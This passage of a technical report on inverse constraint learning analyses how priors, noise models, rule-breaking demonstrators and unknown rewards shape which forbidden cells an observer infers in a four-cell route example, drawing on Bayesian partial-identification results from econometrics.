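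These are upper bounds, and Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so real tasks may need far fewer samples. Their other algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Its bound is never worse than BEAR's, and in the grid worlds, where 5% of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies.

### An inner bound without a known reward

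*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) computes an inner bound when the demonstrators have different rewards that the observer doesn't know. The constraints are budgets on expected total cost, and each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to other cars. If two drivers keep within such a budget, so does anyone whose average feature totals lie between theirs. Every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all their weighted averages, is therefore safe, even if the demonstrators drove poorly for their own goals. The paper also proves that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull there are rewards and constraints that make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to ten cells, the method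 consistently returned safe policies over 100 random seeds, whereas methods that learned the constraint as a shared penalty did not. In a driving simulator, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When it could find no policy inside the hull, it used a default controller that stood still in front of the intersection. In the four-cell example, a demonstrator who always takes route 2 gives a hull containing only that policy. Without the reward, the observer can't tell that route 1 was the better choice, and so learns nothing about $p$ and $q$.

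## How the prior decides what is ruled out

In the four-cell example, none of the three methods can distinguish $p$ from $q$ from the demonstrations, however many trips the agent makes along route 2. Only the prior can distinguish them, and a prior is easy to overlook because it often looks like a tuning parameter.

### Why more trips don't help

The argument has three steps.

1. As long as $C$ leaves the demonstrations legal, it affects the likelihood only through $Z(C)$, and so only through the routes it blocks.
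2. Two sets that block the same routes therefore have the same likelihood. The sets $\{p\}$, $\{q\}$ and $\{p,q\}$ all block route 1 and nothing else.
3. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of two posterior probabilities is the ratio of the likelihoods times the ratio of the priors:

$$\frac{P(C_1\mid\mathcal D)}{P(C_2\mid\mathcal D)}=\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid C_1)}{P(\mathcal D\mid C_2)}\times\frac{P(C_1)}{P(C_2)}.$$

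When the likelihoods are equal, the first factor on the right is 1 for any number of demonstrations, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio. The demonstrations can change the total probability of the three sets, but not the share each set has of that total.

Scobee and Sastry observe that the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues lets the observer rank possible constraints with a cost function but offers no way to choose that function. They propose the likelihood as a principled ranking. The likelihood ranks constraint sets that block different routes, but it is equal for sets that block the same routes, so ranking those requires another criterion.

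The prior can also dominate for a long time when the likelihoods are not exactly tied. Suppose forbidding a cell would remove only 0.1% of the remaining route probability, and the cell's prior probability of being forbidden is 0.1. The log-odds that it is forbidden start at $-2.2$ and rise by about 0.001 with each demonstration that avoids it, so the observer needs about 2,200 such demonstrations to reach even odds. After 100, the probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.109.

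### What does break a tie

Equal likelihoods depend on hard constraints, predictable moves and a fixed task, and changing any of these can separate the sets.

A finite penalty makes it possible to distinguish $\{p,q\}$ from $\{p\}$, as in the Bayesian example, but not $\{p\}$ from $\{q\}$. Random outcomes can distinguish those two. If a step beside $p$ risks slipping into $p$, and no step carries a similar risk for $q$, an agent that avoids that step gives evidence about $p$ alone.

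A new task is the most reliable remedy. Suppose a different delivery has one route through $p$, with weight 3, and one route with no doubtful cells, with weight 1. If the agent takes the route through $p$, $p$ is allowed and $q$ is almost certainly what closes route 1. If the agent takes the other route, the odds that $p$ is forbidden rise fourfold. The probability of being forbidden, which was two-thirds for each cell, rises to 0.889 for $p$ and falls to 0.556 for $q$. Further detours push $p$ towards 1 and $q$ back to its prior value of 0.5, because a forbidden $p$ is enough to explain the demonstrations, which then contain no information about $q$.

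Partial routes help under the same condition. Papadimitriou and colleagues can use isolated state-action pairs, and a single recording of an agent standing in $p$ would settle the question. But a fragment of a trip along route 2 adds no information to the whole trip. Similarly, the rankings that Papadimitriou and Brown collect would separate the two cells if a person ranked a route that crossed $p$ but not $q$.

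Action and feature constraints may break ties because they make behavior in one place evidence about others. If route 1 is the only route with a diagonal move, a ban on diagonals and a ban on $p$ explain the detour equally well. A diagonal move anywhere in the demonstrations rules out the ban on diagonals and leaves the ban on $p$. Now suppose $p$ is grass and $q$ and $r$ are gravel. An observer who assumes that the rule concerns terrain learns from the visit to $r$ that gravel is allowed, so grass must be forbidden. The data resolve this tie only because the observer has already excluded every constraint set that treats $q$ differently from $r$.

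### The four-cell example under other priors

Suppose the observer thinks that $p$ has a prior probability of 0.5 of being forbidden but that $q$, a stretch of ordinary pavement, has one of only 0.01. Once the trips have shown that route 1 is closed, the probability that $q$ is forbidden is

$$P(q\mid\text{route 1 closed})=\frac{0.01}{1-0.5\times0.99}=\frac{0.01}{0.505}\approx0.02,$$

and it stays there. For $p$ the limit is 0.99. A rule that calls a cell allowed when its probability of being allowed is at least 95% will therefore call $q$ allowed, and a planner that follows the rule may cross it. The worst-case bounds leave $q$ undetermined. The observer's 2% comes from the prior, because the demonstrations are exactly as probable if $q$ is the only forbidden cell.

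If every cell instead has the same prior probability of being forbidden, that probability matters differently for $s$ than for $p$.

| Trips along route 2 | $s$, prior 0.5 | $s$, prior 0.1 | $p$, prior 0.5 | $p$, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 30 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

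Two observers with these priors start far apart on $s$ but nearly agree after thirty trips, because an agent would take the route through $s$ a quarter of the time if $s$ were allowed. They continue to disagree about $p$ no matter how many trips they see. If both cells have the same prior probability $\pi$ of being forbidden, the posterior probability that $p$ is forbidden tends to $1/(2-\pi)$ as the number of trips grows.

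The prior has more influence when there are more doubtful cells. Suppose a closed route has 30 doubtful cells, each with a prior of 0.001. Once the observer is certain the route is closed, each cell has a 0.034 probability of being forbidden, so all 30 count as allowed under the 95% rule, even though at least one must be forbidden.

### A size penalty is a prior

Many methods discourage large constraint sets by subtracting a penalty $\alpha$ for each forbidden cell. If cells are independently forbidden with probability $\pi$, the logarithm of the prior is

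$$\ln P(C)=\text{constant}-|C|\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

so maximising the log-likelihood minus $\alpha|C|$ gives the MAP estimate for $\alpha=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. A prior of 0.1 costs $\ln 9\approx2.2$ per forbidden cell, a prior of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a prior of 0.5 costs nothing. Anyone who picks a value for $\alpha$ has therefore also stated how common forbidden cells are.

At a prior of 0.1, each forbidden cell carries a log-prior penalty of about 2.2. After one trip in the example, the MAP estimate is the empty set, because forbidding $p$ raises the log-likelihood by only 1.18. After two trips the gain is 2.36, so the estimate becomes $\{p\}$ or $\{q\}$ and stays there through the seventh trip. Forbidding $s$ as well adds 0.288 per trip. This total gain first exceeds the penalty at the eighth trip, when $s$ enters the estimate and the posterior probability that $s$ is forbidden also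 passes one-half. The estimate never becomes $\{p,q\}$, because forbidding the second cell would add another penalty without blocking any more routes. The penalty is the same for $p$ and $q$, so it favors neither.

Stopping rules contain a prior too. Requiring the total log-likelihood to rise by at least 3, the alternative rule discussed under maximum likelihood, is equivalent to a prior of 4.7% per cell when the search adds one piece at a time. Scobee and Sastry's rule compares the gain per demonstration with a threshold $d$, which is the same as comparing the total gain with $Nd$. The equivalent prior is

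$$\pi=\frac{1}{1+e^{Nd}}.$$

For $d=0.1$ this probability is 0.48 with one demonstration, 0.27 with ten and about 1 in 22,000 with a hundred. The observer behaves as if forbidden cells were rarer with more demonstrations, so the rule can keep allowing $s$ after any number of trips. The sparsity penalty that Anwar and colleagues add to an averaged likelihood scales in the same way.

The prior's effect also depends on what counts as one constraint. If grass covers 20 cells and each constraint has a prior probability of 0.1, forbidding grass as a single feature lowers the log prior by 2.2, while forbidding the same 20 cells one at a time lowers it by 44. Both rule out the same cells, so the difference comes entirely from the list of features someone wrote down.

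Some priors have no formula. In the running example of the survey by Liu and colleagues, the learner finds a direct path that the expert didn't take and infers that the region that path crosses must be infeasible. The demonstration implies only that something on the path is forbidden. Marking the whole region as infeasible adds the assumption that constraints come in blocks, which is often sensible.

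### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Giving every subset of cells the same prior probability gives each cell a 50% chance of being forbidden, independently of the others. This is an assumption, though an observer may choose equal probabilities to avoid taking a position. Scobee and Sastry give every constraint set the same probability, and the survey describes the prior in the Bayesian method of Papadimitriou and colleagues as uninformative.

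Under the uniform prior, a grid of 81 cells has about 40 forbidden cells on average, and the chance that fewer than ten are forbidden is about 1 in 8 trillion. On Scobee and Sastry's 9-by-9 grid, the straight route along the bottom has seven cells between the start and the goal. The prior probability that all seven are free is 1/128, so before seeing any demonstrations, the observer is 99% sure that this route is closed.

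Forbidding a cell that no demonstration visits never lowers the likelihood, so with independent priors, the probability that the cell is forbidden can't fall below its prior value. If that value is one half for each of the 81 cells and one demonstration crosses nine of them, the posterior expected number of forbidden cells among the other 72 is at least 36.

A prior can be uniform over the number of forbidden cells instead of over the sets of forbidden cells. Suppose the observer makes every number from 0 to 81 equally probable, and then makes all sets of that size equally probable. Each cell still has a 50% chance of being forbidden, but the cells are no longer independent. Learning that nine cells are free now lowers the probability that each of the others is forbidden to 1/11. Before counting the evidence from routes not taken, the observer therefore expects about 6.5 forbidden cells among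 the remaining 72, compared with 36 under the prior that is uniform over sets.

A uniform prior also depends on the grid. Splitting $p$ into two smaller cells on the four-cell map increases the number of ways to close route 1 from three to seven, and $q$ is forbidden in four of the seven. The limit for $q$ falls from 0.667 to 0.571, although the environment is the same. Per-cell penalties also depend on the grid. With a penalty of 2.2 per cell, an obstacle of one square metre has a total penalty of 2.2 on a map with one-metre cells and 8.8 on a map with half-metre cells.

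### Sparse, connected and template priors

A sparse prior assumes that most cells are free. It suits open ground with a few hazards and produces short lists of constraints. It can also mark too many cells as free, as in the route with 30 doubtful cells, because it always makes one forbidden cell more probable than several. If a pond blocks a route across ten cells, a sparse prior favors explaining the blockage by a single post in an unknown position.

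Connected priors give more probability to sets whose forbidden cells lie next to each other. One such prior divides a set's probability by 9 for each forbidden cell, as before, and by 3 for each pair of neighbouring cells where one is allowed and the other forbidden. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are neighbours, $p$ is also beside a known wall, and $q$ is also beside the allowed cell $r$.

| Set | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Relative prior |
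|---|---|---|
| $\{p\}$ | $p$ and $q$ | 1/27 |
| $\{q\}$ | wall and $p$; $p$ and $q$; $q$ and $r$ | 1/243 |
| $\{p,q\}$ | $q$ and $r$ | 1/243 |

The ratio is 9 to 1 to 1, so the limits are 0.91 for $p$ and 0.18 for $q$, compared with 0.53 each without the neighbour rule. The visit to $r$ now affects $q$, and a wall the observer already knew about affects $p$. Whether these changes are justified depends on whether walls in this kind of place really do continue. Chou and colleagues relied on a similar preference when they looked for the consistent set in which neighbours differ least.

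Template priors allow only constraints from a list, such as the library of plausible constraints that Scobee and Sastry mention. A template can rule out almost every candidate. For example, only 2,025 of the $2^{81}$ subsets of a 9-by-9 grid are rectangles. Worst-case methods that assume box-shaped constraints get their strong results this way. They assign no probabilities, but excluding all other shapes has the same effect as giving them a prior probability of zero.

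A prior of zero behaves differently from a small prior. Suppose the agent has made ten trips along route 2 and then crosses $p$ on another delivery, which proves that $p$ is allowed. Something must be closing route 1, and $q$ is the only remaining candidate. With a prior of 0.5 for $s$, the posterior probability that $q$ is forbidden depends on the prior for $q$ as follows.

| Prior for $q$ | After ten trips | After twenty trips |
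|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.43 | above 0.999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a prior of one in a million, the observer recovers within twenty trips, but with a prior of zero the observer never does. The observer then has to treat the whole record as a coincidence, because every set left in the library gives ten trips a probability of about one in a million or less. Such low likelihoods are a useful warning that the library is wrong, but an algorithm that normalises the posterior without checking them will report the least bad set in the library with full confidence.

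### What econometrics says about ties

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because economic data often fit a range of explanations equally well. They call a quantity partially identified, or set-identified, when more than one value would produce the same distribution of data. Those values form the identified set, and no sample can show which of them is correct.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model by specifying a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. He says that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", however, because the data are uninformative about some quantities, whose prior and posterior distributions are identical. In the four-cell example the probability for $p$ does move, from 0.5 to 0.667, and an observer could easily take this for learning about $p$. It is the product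 of two factors:

$$P(p)=P(\text{route 1 closed})\times P(p\mid\text{route 1 closed}).$$

The trips raise the first factor from 0.75 to nearly 1. The second is 2/3 before any trips and 2/3 after all of them.

Poirier also warns that improper priors, whose total is infinite, can produce posteriors that don't add up to 1. This could happen if an observer gave equal weight to every possible length of a wall and no demonstrated route went near its far end. The demonstrations would put no upper limit on the wall's length, so there would be no valid posterior.

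Evidence does accumulate against explanations outside the identified set. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows this for parameters that the data restrict only through inequalities. The posterior falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified region and stays above a positive constant inside it, if the region has an interior. Likewise, in the four-cell example, the probability that $s$ is allowed eventually shrinks by about a quarter with each trip, while $\{q\}$ keeps a share of the probability set by its prior.

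This has an awkward consequence for credible sets, which contain the truth with a stated posterior probability. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the smallest credible set, called the highest-posterior-density set, leaves out parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets, which must contain the true value at a stated rate whatever that value is, extend beyond the edges of the estimated set to allow for error in estimating those edges.

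In the penalty example from the start of the report, the behaviour shows only that the penalty exceeds 1. Suppose the observer also knows that it is at most 10. Every value from 1 to 10 then fits equally well. With a uniform prior, a 90% credible interval that drops 5% at each end runs from 1.45 to 9.55. If the true penalty is 1.2, this interval misses it in every dataset, however large. With a prior density proportional to one over the penalty, the highest-density 90% interval runs from 1 to 7.94. It excludes the largest penalties, which are the closest to a real prohibition.

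The same thing happens with constraint sets. If we ignore $s$ and use priors of 0.5 for $p$ and 0.01 for $q$, the posterior probability of $\{p\}$ is 98% once we know that route 1 is closed. A 95% credible set therefore contains only $\{p\}$ and excludes $\{q\}$ and $\{p,q\}$, although they explain the behaviour just as well.

### A class of priors instead of one

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, remove the part of the prior that causes the disagreement. They split the prior into a revisable part, which covers what the data can reveal, and an unrevisable part, which is a conditional prior over everything else. In the example, the revisable part covers which routes are open, and the unrevisable part covers which cells close the others. The observer specifies only the revisable part and considers every possible conditional prior.

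This gives each event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the lower end is the posterior probability that the identified set lies entirely inside the event, and the upper end is the posterior probability that the set overlaps the event. For the event "$q$ is forbidden", the lower end is 0, because whenever route 1 is closed, under some conditional prior the closure is due entirely to $p$. The upper end is the probability that route 1 is closed. The table uses the revisable part of the 0.5 prior.

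| Event | One trip, single prior | One trip, all conditional priors | Ten trips, single prior | Ten trips, all conditional priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ or $q$ is forbidden | 0.916 | 0.916 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| $q$ is forbidden | 0.611 | 0 to 0.916 | 0.667 | 0 to above 0.999 |
| $s$ is forbidden | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The range for $q$ grows as the data accumulate because the observer becomes surer that route 1 is closed, and $q$ may be the reason. In the limit the range runs from 0 to 1, which matches the worst-case answer of "undetermined". Unlike the worst-case bounds, this method gives $s$ a probability, because a noisily optimal agent would sometimes have used route 3. It also keeps the conclusion that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden, which the inner and outer bounds lose. Giacomini and Kitagawa's general result is that the set of posterior means converges to the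 identified set if that set is convex (in one dimension, has no gaps), and otherwise to its convex hull, which fills the gaps.

*Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) considers whether a property is consistent with the data or ruled out by them. The trips along route 2 rule out an open route 1 but not a forbidden $q$. The 95% rule with a 1% prior clears $q$ anyway, so in that case the prior rules out a forbidden $q$. The question is useful in practice because it separates what the data rule out from what the prior rules out.

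Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much a single prior narrows the credible region. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of the ordinary credible region's width to the width of the robust region, which has to hold its stated probability under every conditional prior. In the penalty example, the robust region has to cover everything from 1 to 10. The uniform prior gives a region 10% narrower than that, and the prior that favours small penalties gives one 23% narrower.

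Giacomini and Kitagawa apply their method to a model of how an economy responds to a change in monetary policy. Economists often restrict such models only by the sign of certain responses, for example by assuming that a rate rise doesn't increase prices. Giacomini and Kitagawa find that sign restrictions alone have little identifying power, so the standard Bayesian results come largely from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Adding restrictions that set some responses to zero narrows the range of possible results and makes the choice of prior matter less.

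### The case for an informative prior, and the case against

Engineers usually know something about the places where their robots work. For example, walls tend to continue, most of a warehouse floor is free, and pavements are rarely closed. An observer who ignores this knowledge must leave $q$ undetermined, even if similar cells have been open in every building surveyed.

The 2% for $q$ can also be correct. Suppose that, across many towns, cells like $p$ are forbidden half the time and cells like $q$ one time in a hundred, independently. Among 1,000 towns where route 1 is closed, about 20 will have a forbidden $q$. An observer who treats $q$ as allowed will be wrong in those 20, while one who insists on certainty will avoid it needlessly in the other 980. Counts from other towns can supply these frequencies, but no number of trips in one town can.

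The worst-case approach also relies on assumptions, such as the family of shapes behind its strongest results. An informative prior can treat such an assumption as probable rather than certain. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) studies this for assumptions that are scientifically reasonable but open to dispute, using a mixture prior that puts only some of its weight on the assumption.

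Suppose the observer is 90% sure that pavement is never forbidden, and otherwise gives $q$ a prior probability of 0.5 of being forbidden. The same prior for $p$ is 0.5 in both cases. If the assumption holds, a closed route 1 proves that $p$ is forbidden. If it doesn't, $p$ and $q$ remain equally likely to be forbidden. After a long run of trips, the weight on the assumption settles at 0.857 and the probability that $q$ is forbidden at 0.095, so the 95% rule no longer clears $q$. If the agent later crosses $p$ while still avoiding route 1, the weight on the assumption falls to nearly zero and $q$ becomes almost certainly forbidden. An observer who was certain of the assumption could never reach that conclusion.

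The main objection is that the demonstrations can't be used to detect a mistake in the unrevisable part of the prior. If cells like $q$ are really forbidden one time in five, the correct limit is 0.33, not 0.02, but the observer sees the same trips along route 2 either way. Some extra trips correct a wrong prior about $s$, but a wrong prior about $q$ lasts until a new task exposes it, and the robot may enter $q$ on that task. Counts from other places help only if the new place resembles them. If a builder has just dug up the pavement on one street, the frequency across towns is a poor guide to that street.

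Researchers also tend to choose the prior's parameters for convenience. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* refers only to "a suitable prior" in its summary of earlier Bayesian work. The posterior mean that a planner receives does not separate the prior's contribution from the data's, so a badly chosen prior is hard to spot.

An observer can also use a limited class of priors instead of one prior or all priors. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, consider the priors close to a benchmark, and Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, review other ways of building such a class. In the example, an observer might hold $p$ at 0.5 and let the prior for $q$ range from 0.001 to 0.2. The limit for $q$ then ranges from 0.002 to 0.33. This is much narrower than 0 to 1, but the 95% rule still depends on which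 prior in the class is correct.

With a class of priors, a plan made before the data arrive can look wrong afterwards. Suppose exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is forbidden, and the observer allows any probability for which one it is. A guard who knows the answer tosses a fair coin out of sight. He announces "match" if the coin shows heads and $p$ is forbidden, or tails and $q$ is forbidden, and "no match" otherwise. Before the announcement, the probability of heads is one-half, so a worst-case observer would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads. After "match", the probability of heads equals the probability that $p$ is forbidden, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After "no match", it equals the probability that $q$ is forbidden, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. The same observer would therefore pay nothing for the ticket after either announcement.

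Statisticians use the name Gamma-minimax for the rule of planning ahead for the worst prior. Conditional Gamma-minimax is the rule of waiting for the data, updating every prior, and then guarding against the worst posterior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) traces the source of this inconsistency and argues for the conditional rule. Giacomini and Kitagawa don't take a side on whether one prior or many is right. They suggest reporting the ordinary Bayesian result next to the range, which for $q$ would mean printing 0.02 beside "0 to 1".

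## When the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong

All the conclusions so far depend on the observer's assumptions about which reward the demonstrator pursued, how well it pursued that reward, which moves it could make, and whether it obeyed the rule. To conclude that a visited cell is allowed, the observer only needs to assume that the demonstrator obeyed the rule. To conclude that an avoided cell is forbidden, the observer needs the other three assumptions, because it infers that the demonstrator would otherwise have gone there. An observer with the wrong reward, noise model or dynamics model therefore tends to mark allowed cells as forbidden, while a demonstrator who breaks the rule leads the observer to mark forbidden cells as allowed.

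### A wrong noise model

After ten trips along route 2, the noisily optimal model puts the probability that $s$ is forbidden at 0.95, because a noisy agent would sometimes take route 3 if it were open. An exact optimiser never would, because route 2 costs less. If the demonstrator is an exact optimiser, the trips give no evidence about $s$, and the probability should stay at the prior, 0.5. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how strongly cost deters the demonstrator.

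| Each extra unit of cost makes a route | Chance of route 2 if only route 1 is closed | Probability that $s$ is forbidden after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| no less likely (random choice) | 1/2 | 0.999 |
| 3 times less likely | 3/4 | 0.947 |
| 9 times less likely | 9/10 | 0.741 |
| impossible, if a cheaper one is open (exact optimiser) | 1 | 0.5 |

The more careless the observer believes the demonstrator to be, the more strongly it takes the fact that the demonstrator never strayed as evidence of a constraint. Maximum likelihood has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.1, the greedy algorithm returns $\{p,s\}$ under the 3-to-1 model and only $\{p\}$ under the exact model.

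Keeping several constraint sets doesn't remove the dependence on assumptions about the demonstrator. Suppose the observer keeps every set whose likelihood is at least 15% of the highest, roughly the cutoff in a conventional 95% likelihood-ratio test for one unknown number. The sets with the highest likelihood close route 1 and forbid $s$, and they give the trips a probability of 1. Sets that close route 1 but allow $s$ give $N$ trips a probability of $(3/4)^N$, which is 0.178 after six trips and 0.133 after seven. From the seventh trip on, every set the observer keeps forbids $s$, so $s$ is labelled "guaranteed unsafe". Seven trips by an exact optimiser would lead to the same label even if $s$ were free.

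The opposite mistake is to assume that a noisy demonstrator is an exact optimiser. The observer then concludes with certainty from one trip along route 2 that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden, although a noisy agent makes that trip 23% of the time when nothing is forbidden. Allowing for bounded suboptimality prevents this error, but in the example an allowance large enough to do so also removes everything the observer had learned about route 1.

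The observer could also try to infer the noise level from the same trips. Suppose the exact and 3-to-1 models are equally likely beforehand. After ten trips the probability that $s$ is forbidden is 0.65, and it can never rise above two-thirds. An exact optimiser with $s$ free and a noisy one with $s$ forbidden both take route 2 every time, so again only the prior can favour one over the other. A single trip along route 3 would show that $s$ is allowed and that the demonstrator is noisy.

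These calculations also assume that the trips are independent. If a courier chose route 2 on the first day and then repeated it out of habit, the ten trips reflect a single choice. The record then supports only the one-trip figures, 0.567 for $s$ and 0.916 for "$p$ or $q$".

### Demonstrators who break the rule

Suppose route 1 is off limits, and a courier takes route 2 nine times and route 1 once, in a hurry. Under hard constraints, that one trip leads all three framings to treat $p$ and $q$ as allowed. The greedy algorithm can no longer select either, the posterior probability that either is forbidden falls to zero, and the inner bound contains both. No number of later detours can reverse this, because a likelihood of zero stays zero.

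Only the empty set and $\{s\}$ remain, and both explain the ten trips poorly, with likelihoods of about 1.3 and 2.9 in a million. Bayes' rule assigns the two sets posterior probabilities of 31% and 69%, and a planner would send the robot down route 1.

A finite penalty keeps a better explanation available. Suppose that using route 1 costs the courier two extra units and that $s$ is allowed. The three routes then have weights 1, 3 and 1, and the comparison with an unpenalised courier is

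$$\frac{(3/5)^9\times(1/5)}{(3/13)^9\times(9/13)}\approx\frac{0.0020}{0.0000013}\approx 1{,}570.$$

The nine detours now count, and they outweigh the one trip along route 1 by about 1,570 to 1. This is the advantage of BICRL's finite penalty. However, the observer can no longer prove that visited cells are free, which was the one kind of conclusion that needed almost no assumptions.

Modelling the rule as a penalty also assumes that the courier broke it deliberately, judging the route worth the penalty. The courier may instead have forgotten the rule. Suppose the rule is absolute, but on one trip in ten the courier chooses as if nothing were forbidden. The probability of the record is then 0.0027, close to the 0.0020 under the penalty, so ten trips aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A change of task could distinguish them, because if routes 2 and 3 both became five units worse,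 a courier who accepts the penalty would take route 1 on 98% of trips, while a forgetful one would still avoid it on nine trips in ten. If the rule is absolute, a robot that learned the penalty would then break it on almost every trip.

Liu and colleagues tested contaminated demonstrations in their benchmark by having the experts take some random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the routes contained a violation. As that share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. GACL and BC2L, a method that trains a classifier to separate expert routes from generated ones, deteriorated most. Even MECL, the most robust method, did significantly worse at 80%. A neural constraint of this kind can tolerate some violations because its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a demonstrated visit to a cell shifts the cell's score instead of eliminating every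 constraint that forbids it.

### Constraints that hold on average

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) considers constraints that apply on average, such as a limit of 3 units of energy on the average trip, so some trips may exceed the limit. A soft constraint can explain the record of nine trips on route 2 and one on route 1 without any noise or forgetting. If the courier may use route 1 on at most one trip in ten, on average, and optimises exactly, he will use that full allowance and take route 2 on the other trips.

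The method alternates between two steps. In one, it finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays within a budget $\beta$ under the current cost function $c$, and adds it to a collection $\Pi$. In the other, it adjusts the cost function by solving

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J^{\pi}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\pi_E}(c)\le\beta,$$

where $J^{\pi}(c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Each round pushes the most affordable policies found so far over the budget while keeping the expert within it. Multiplying $c$ and $\beta$ by the same number changes nothing, so the method fixes $\beta$ and learns only $c$. For the courier, a trip along route 1 would have to cost ten times the budget.

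Gaurav and colleagues prove that this loop ends with a policy that generates the same routes as the expert if the optimal policy is unique. The proof does not guarantee that the loop recovers the true constraint. The loop matches the expert by making all other behaviour infeasible, so it too tends to forbid too much. Because the exact step is hard to compute, the algorithm they run replaces the minimum with a weighted mixture of policies. The guarantee does not cover this version, though it still converged in their experiments. On two grids and two pole-balancing tasks, the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

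A soft constraint needs more data than a hard one, because the observer has to estimate an average. If the observer sees one violation in ten trips, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A limit on the average is also unsuitable where one violation is too many, as at a cliff edge. Soft constraints don't protect the observer from a poor demonstrator either. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn some alternative constraint that makes those demonstrations optimal.

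Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn a price instead of a budget. Their method fits a penalty for each state, action and feature on top of the known reward, in environments where actions can misfire. It then converts each penalty $x$ into a probability that the thing is forbidden:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

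where $\sigma$ pools the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the penalties. Despite its name, this probability measures the size of the penalty and not the strength of the evidence. A penalty of exactly zero gets a $\zeta$ of 0.27, and the formula has no term for the number of demonstrations. As a score with a cutoff it works well. On the 9-by-9 grid of Scobee and Sastry, treating everything with $\zeta$ of at least 0.6 as forbidden did as well as their greedy algorithm or better. But a planner shouldn't read $\zeta=0.27$ as a 27% risk.

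### Unknown rewards

All these penalties sit on top of a reward that the observer knows. Without that knowledge, a prohibition and a strong dislike are interchangeable. In the maximum-entropy model, the weight of a route under constraint set $C$ is

$$e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb 1[\xi\text{ obeys }C]=\lim_{M\to\infty}e^{R(\xi)-M\,n_C(\xi)},$$

where $n_C(\xi)$ is the number of forbidden cells the route crosses. For large enough $M$, no realistic record would separate the two descriptions.

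An ordinary preference can be mistaken for a constraint. Suppose nothing is forbidden, but the courier values the shade on route 2 at four units of cost. The weight of route 2 rises from 3 to 243, out of a total of 253, so the courier takes it on 96% of trips. The probability of taking it ten times in a row is then 0.67, so the record fits this courier nearly as well as one who may use only route 2. An observer who assumes the original costs would be more than 99.9% sure that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden.

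If the reward is free to vary, maximum likelihood with a penalty on the size of the constraint set would return no constraints, since a reward alone can explain the demonstrations. The Bayesian observer needs a prior over rewards as well as constraints, and the posterior split between "forbidden" and "disliked" mostly repeats the prior one. In the worst-case approach, the observer no longer has a higher-reward route to compare with, so it can't certify any cell as forbidden. The inner bound, $\{r\}$, still holds because it never depended on the reward, and so does the convex hull of safe policies that Lindner and colleagues compute.

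Even an approximately correct reward can lead to a policy that breaks the true constraint. Counterfactual KKT, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the gradient of the reward, which is how the reward changes with a small change in state or action. They replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to match either the reward's values alone or both its values and its gradients. The table gives the number of steps, in a run of 1,000, on which the resulting policy broke the true constraint. ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from fixed datasets that may include unsafe routes, has the true reward here.

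| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | True reward | Network, values only | Network, values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The last four columns are averages over ten random seeds, and results vary widely between seeds. Counterfactual KKT beats ICSDICE on every task when it uses the true reward, but loses on two tasks when it uses a network that matches only the values. This is a mild test because both networks learned from the true reward. An observer who had to guess the reward from behaviour would probably do worse.

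### Demonstrators with different aims

Having several demonstrators can help separate constraints from preferences, since a constraint applies to all of them and a preference may not. Shah and colleagues use this idea in their Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI) algorithm, which they apply to a grid world where some agents prefer grass and others prefer rocks. MOCI estimates the probability that each type of agent produced a given route, and it counts the route in proportion to that probability when it refits each type's reward weights.

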